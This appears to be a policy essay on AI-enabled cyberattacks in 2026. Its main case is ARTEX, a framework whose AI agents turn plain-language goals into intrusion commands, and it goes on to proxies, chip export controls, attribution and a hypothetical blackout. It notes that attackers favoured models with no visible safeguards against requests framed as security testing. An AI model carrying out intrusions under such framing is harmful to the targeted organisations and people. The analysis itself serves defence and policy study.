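In late 2026, British and American agencies warned about AI-enabled attacks. Much of their concern was about ARTEX, an open-source program that tests a network's security by attacking it. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands with little further human help. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. People with minimal technical skill could attack several targets at once.

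ARTEX has no AI model of its own and works with whichever one the user connects. Attackers mostly chose Flash models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which are cheap and have no visible safeguards against requests framed as security testing.

The developer withdrew the program on 8 October, but other people had already copied it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the withdrawal, though some belonged to researchers and legitimate security testers.

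The NCSC said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The tools also generate so much activity that defenders can easily detect them, although later versions may be stealthier.

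Three weeks earlier, British officials had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both statements can be true if AI-assisted attacks rose from a low level while total attacks rose much less.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) followed on 5 December and reported that attackers had used such tools since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. ThreatRoundup notes that the FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents, and that people still chose the targets.

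The FBI writes "super intelligence" because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use that term for AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The hackers were using ordinary AI models. The new term will not make it easier for Washington to state a red line about actual superintelligence.

Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that both governments and criminals use ARTEX. The cases that the FBI, Microsoft and Amazon described can be sorted only roughly.

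| Target | Attacker | What the attacker gained or wanted |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean financial institutions | Probably criminals, since the FBI describes the motive as financial | Personal information on about 67,000 people |
| ConnectWise, an IT-management software company | Chinese state-backed actors, according to Microsoft | Access to the systems of more than 2,250 downstream customers |
| Holders of accounts for AI models | Groups linked to China, according to Amazon, with no clear state role | Stolen access to AI models, used to steal more |
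| Cryptocurrency exchanges | Not identified | A way past identity checks, using faked video |

None of these cases was an attempt by a regional state to coerce a neighbour.

British figures, which cover cyber incidents both with and without AI, show heavy state activity. In a lecture summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the agency had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed about 75% of them were linked to states. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the number of nationally significant incidents had stayed fairly steady and that most now came from hostile governments.

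Those figures predate the autumn rise in AI-assisted attacks. The hostile states Horne named were Russia, China and Iran. Only Iran is a regional power, and it had been at war with Britain's closest ally since February.

### Support for armed proxies

A state usually spends years training, arming and paying a proxy force. Kempkey and colleagues think AI could shorten this process, for example by helping scattered groups coordinate. They call the evidence thin and know of no case in which AI enabled groups to cooperate when they previously couldn't. So far, human skill has spread rather than AI capability. For instance, Ukrainian counterintelligence investigated reports that people linked to Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones.

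AI could make support for proxies easier or harder to hide. A patron that supplies software over the internet need not send advisers or shipments that someone might photograph. But a captured drone that depends on a particular country's software, maps and satellite links is easier to trace to that country than an old rifle would be.

A group that can buy its own drones and download AI models also needs its patron less. The patron would then find the group harder to restrain and have less reason to sponsor it, since its money would buy less influence.

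Proxy war was widespread before AI deterrence. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the data began in 1946. At least six outside states were supporting sides in Sudan's civil war. These wars had local causes and willing sponsors, and AI deterrence played no part in them.

### Would cheap tools have the same effect?

Cheap drones and open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, could increase regional conflict even without AI deterrence. An illustrative calculation shows why the effects of these technologies are easy to confuse with those of AI deterrence. Suppose a regional state is considering two cyberattacks on its neighbours, each of which would cost 5 to prepare. The first is worth 6 to the state, but the target has a patron, and there is a 10% chance that the patron will retaliate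 and cause damage worth 20. The second is worth 4, and the target has no patron.

| What changes | Neighbour with a patron | Neighbour without a patron |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 − 5 − 2 = −1 (no attack) | 4 − 5 = −1 (no attack) |
| AI deterrence lowers the chance of retaliation to 2% | 6 − 5 − 0.4 = +0.6 (attack) | 4 − 5 = −1 (no attack) |
| AI tools lower the cost of preparation to 2 | 6 − 2 − 2 = +2 (attack) | 4 − 2 = +2 (attack) |

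An observer who looked only at the neighbour with a patron would see the same new attack in both cases. Cheap tools should also increase attacks on countries that no great power protects, and attacks by criminals, who have never had to worry much about great-power war.

Comparing attacks on countries with and without a patron's protection would help test the paradox, but it would not be enough. AI tools may also make attackers harder to identify, which would make a patron less likely to retaliate. Attacks on protected countries would then rise fastest, as the paradox predicts, even if AI deterrence played no part.

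Timing would be better evidence of whether cheap tools or AI deterrence caused an increase in attacks. If cheap tools are responsible, attacks should increase soon after a better tool is released. If AI deterrence is responsible, they should increase after regional governments notice that the great powers have settled into a standoff. Records of regional leaders considering that standoff in their decisions would be better still. The two causes would be hardest to separate if AI deterrence developed slowly while tools improved every few months, since both would be changing at the same time.

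The evidence from 2026 clearly favours cheap tools over AI deterrence as the explanation for the rise in AI-assisted attacks. The rise came within months of ARTEX's release, criminals took part, and there was no AI deterrence to embolden anyone. The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI tools would increase the volume of attacks by 2027 simply by making known flaws easier to exploit. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026) judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

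AI deterrence could still have an effect later, but anyone claiming to see it would first have to subtract the increase that was happening anyway.

### Patrons' control of chips and models

Patrons have always had some influence over the clients they arm, but AI could give them more. A client can keep using its tanks for some time after the supplier cuts it off, but a state that rents computing power from an American company, or uses a model hosted on that company's servers, could lose access within minutes.

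The United States extended this kind of control in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies need a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using such data centres abroad to run American chips without importing them.

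The rule is a useful but incomplete test of a patron's influence. It is meant to restrain China and does not address coercion of neighbours. But it lets Washington decide what data centres in other countries may do with American chips, which is the power a patron would need over a client. The rule has been in force for less than three weeks, so there is no record yet of how well it works or of a client calling off an attack to keep its chips.

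The rule also does not affect models that people have already downloaded. The NCSC attributed the low cost of recent attacks largely to hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to models hosted by AI companies. Patrons therefore have more control over the largest AI projects than over the lesser uses that the paradox is about.

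Withholding chips may also drive a client away. Kempkey and colleagues cite the Sahel, where three military governments expelled French forces and turned to Russian paramilitaries. They expect cheap drones to make such switches faster, because a new patron needs fewer people and less equipment to replace the old one. A client that lost American computing power could turn to China, and Washington might tolerate behaviour it would rather punish if it expected this.

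### Attribution

Cyberattacks are harder to trace than missile launches. An intrusion using the ARTEX program may leave the word "artex" in the victim's records, but this doesn't identify who used the program. The FBI warns that attackers can also change or fake such traces. The use of a Chinese model isn't evidence that the attacker is Chinese, since people in any country can use one.

When a cyberattack is hard to attribute, it is safer for a state that wants to steal or disrupt. But a great power could also blame its main rival for something a smaller state did, a danger largely absent from the nuclear paradox. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) lists mistaken attribution of a third party's cyberattack among the ways a crisis between the United States and China could escalate. It also notes that breaking into a network to spy looks much like breaking in to prepare an attack.

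Ordinary failures can add to the confusion. In November 2026, the United States had a Microsoft 365 outage, an hours-long nationwide halt to flights, and problems at major banks, all within a few days of the FBI's first ARTEX alert. Officials had not linked any of these failures to ARTEX, according to *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026). During a standoff over AI, officials might have to decide how to respond to such failures before engineers could find the faults.

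### Sabotage as an example to others

Apart from the paradox, sabotage between the great powers could encourage regional states to attack each other by setting a precedent. If the United States and China damaged each other's AI projects and called it self-defence, a regional government could justify attacking its neighbour's data centre in the same way. Kempkey and colleagues argue that practices become normal when states use them in areas without settled rules, and that this weakens the norms restraining other states. They were writing about smaller wars that set precedents for great powers, but the reverse could also happen.

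The extended paradox depends on the great powers being unlikely to fight each other, but imitation could happen even if the great powers were close to war. Imitation should follow publicly known sabotage and use the same methods and excuses, whereas the paradox would predict more regional conflict even without any sabotage. In practice the two effects might occur together, because MAIM would probably require some actual sabotage.

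Some regional states may not need the example. Israel's attacks on Iraqi and Syrian reactors already followed much the same logic as MAIM.

### A hypothetical blackout

In a hypothetical case, Northland, a client of China, has a border dispute with Southland, a client of the United States. Northland's intelligence service sends AI agents into the computers that control Southland's power grid and blacks out the capital for two days. The agents use an open-weight model and run on rented servers in a third country. The blackout also shuts down a data centre that an American AI company operates in Southland. Washington and Beijing are each watching for signs that the other is making a bid for superintelligence.

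Suppose Northland would gain 6 from the attack but lose 2 preparing it. It would lose 20 if the United States retaliated against it, and 200 if the attack set off a great-power clash that spread to its territory.

| AI deterrence | Chance of American retaliation | Chance of a great-power clash | Northland's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, and Washington cares little about Southland | 5% | 0.1% | +2.8 (attacks) |
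| Stable, and Washington cares a great deal | 30% | 0.1% | −2.2 (holds back) |
| Fragile | 5% | 1% | +1 (attacks) |
| Extremely fragile | 5% | 3% | −3 (holds back) |

Under stable AI deterrence, Washington knows enough about Chinese AI projects to see that no sudden bid is under way, so it treats the blackout as a regional attack. If it cares little about Southland, it sends engineers and perhaps imposes sanctions, but if it cares a great deal, it can knock out Northland's servers and be fairly confident that Beijing will not mistake this for an attack on Chinese AI. Stability between the great powers can therefore make American retaliation more likely and protect Southland.

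If Beijing sees little danger to itself, it has little reason to restrain Northland. Southland may answer with a blackout of its own. Healey and Jervis would expect such an exchange to release pressure as long as relations were otherwise calm.

Under fragile AI deterrence, Washington worries more about the data centre than about the capital. American officials have to consider whether China has begun to sabotage American AI under cover of a regional quarrel, and whether Beijing may think its own data centres are next if they attack Northland's servers. These concerns make them slower to retaliate, which protects Northland much as India's caution once protected Pakistan. With these numbers, Northland expects to gain from attacking as long as it puts the chance of a great-power clash below 1.5%.

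Beijing then has to convince Washington that it was not responsible for the attack. It could cut off Northland's access to Chinese chips and rented computing power, although Northland would keep its downloaded model. It could also share intelligence on the attack, but that might reveal how it spies on its own client. If it strengthens the defences of its data centres instead, American officials may conclude that it is preparing a bid for superintelligence.

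Southland has a motive to blame China regardless of the evidence, because the United States would give it more help after a Chinese attack than after one by Northland. Northland could end most of the confusion by admitting responsibility. It would have to do so anyway to win any concessions from Southland in their border dispute, but the United States would then know whom to punish.
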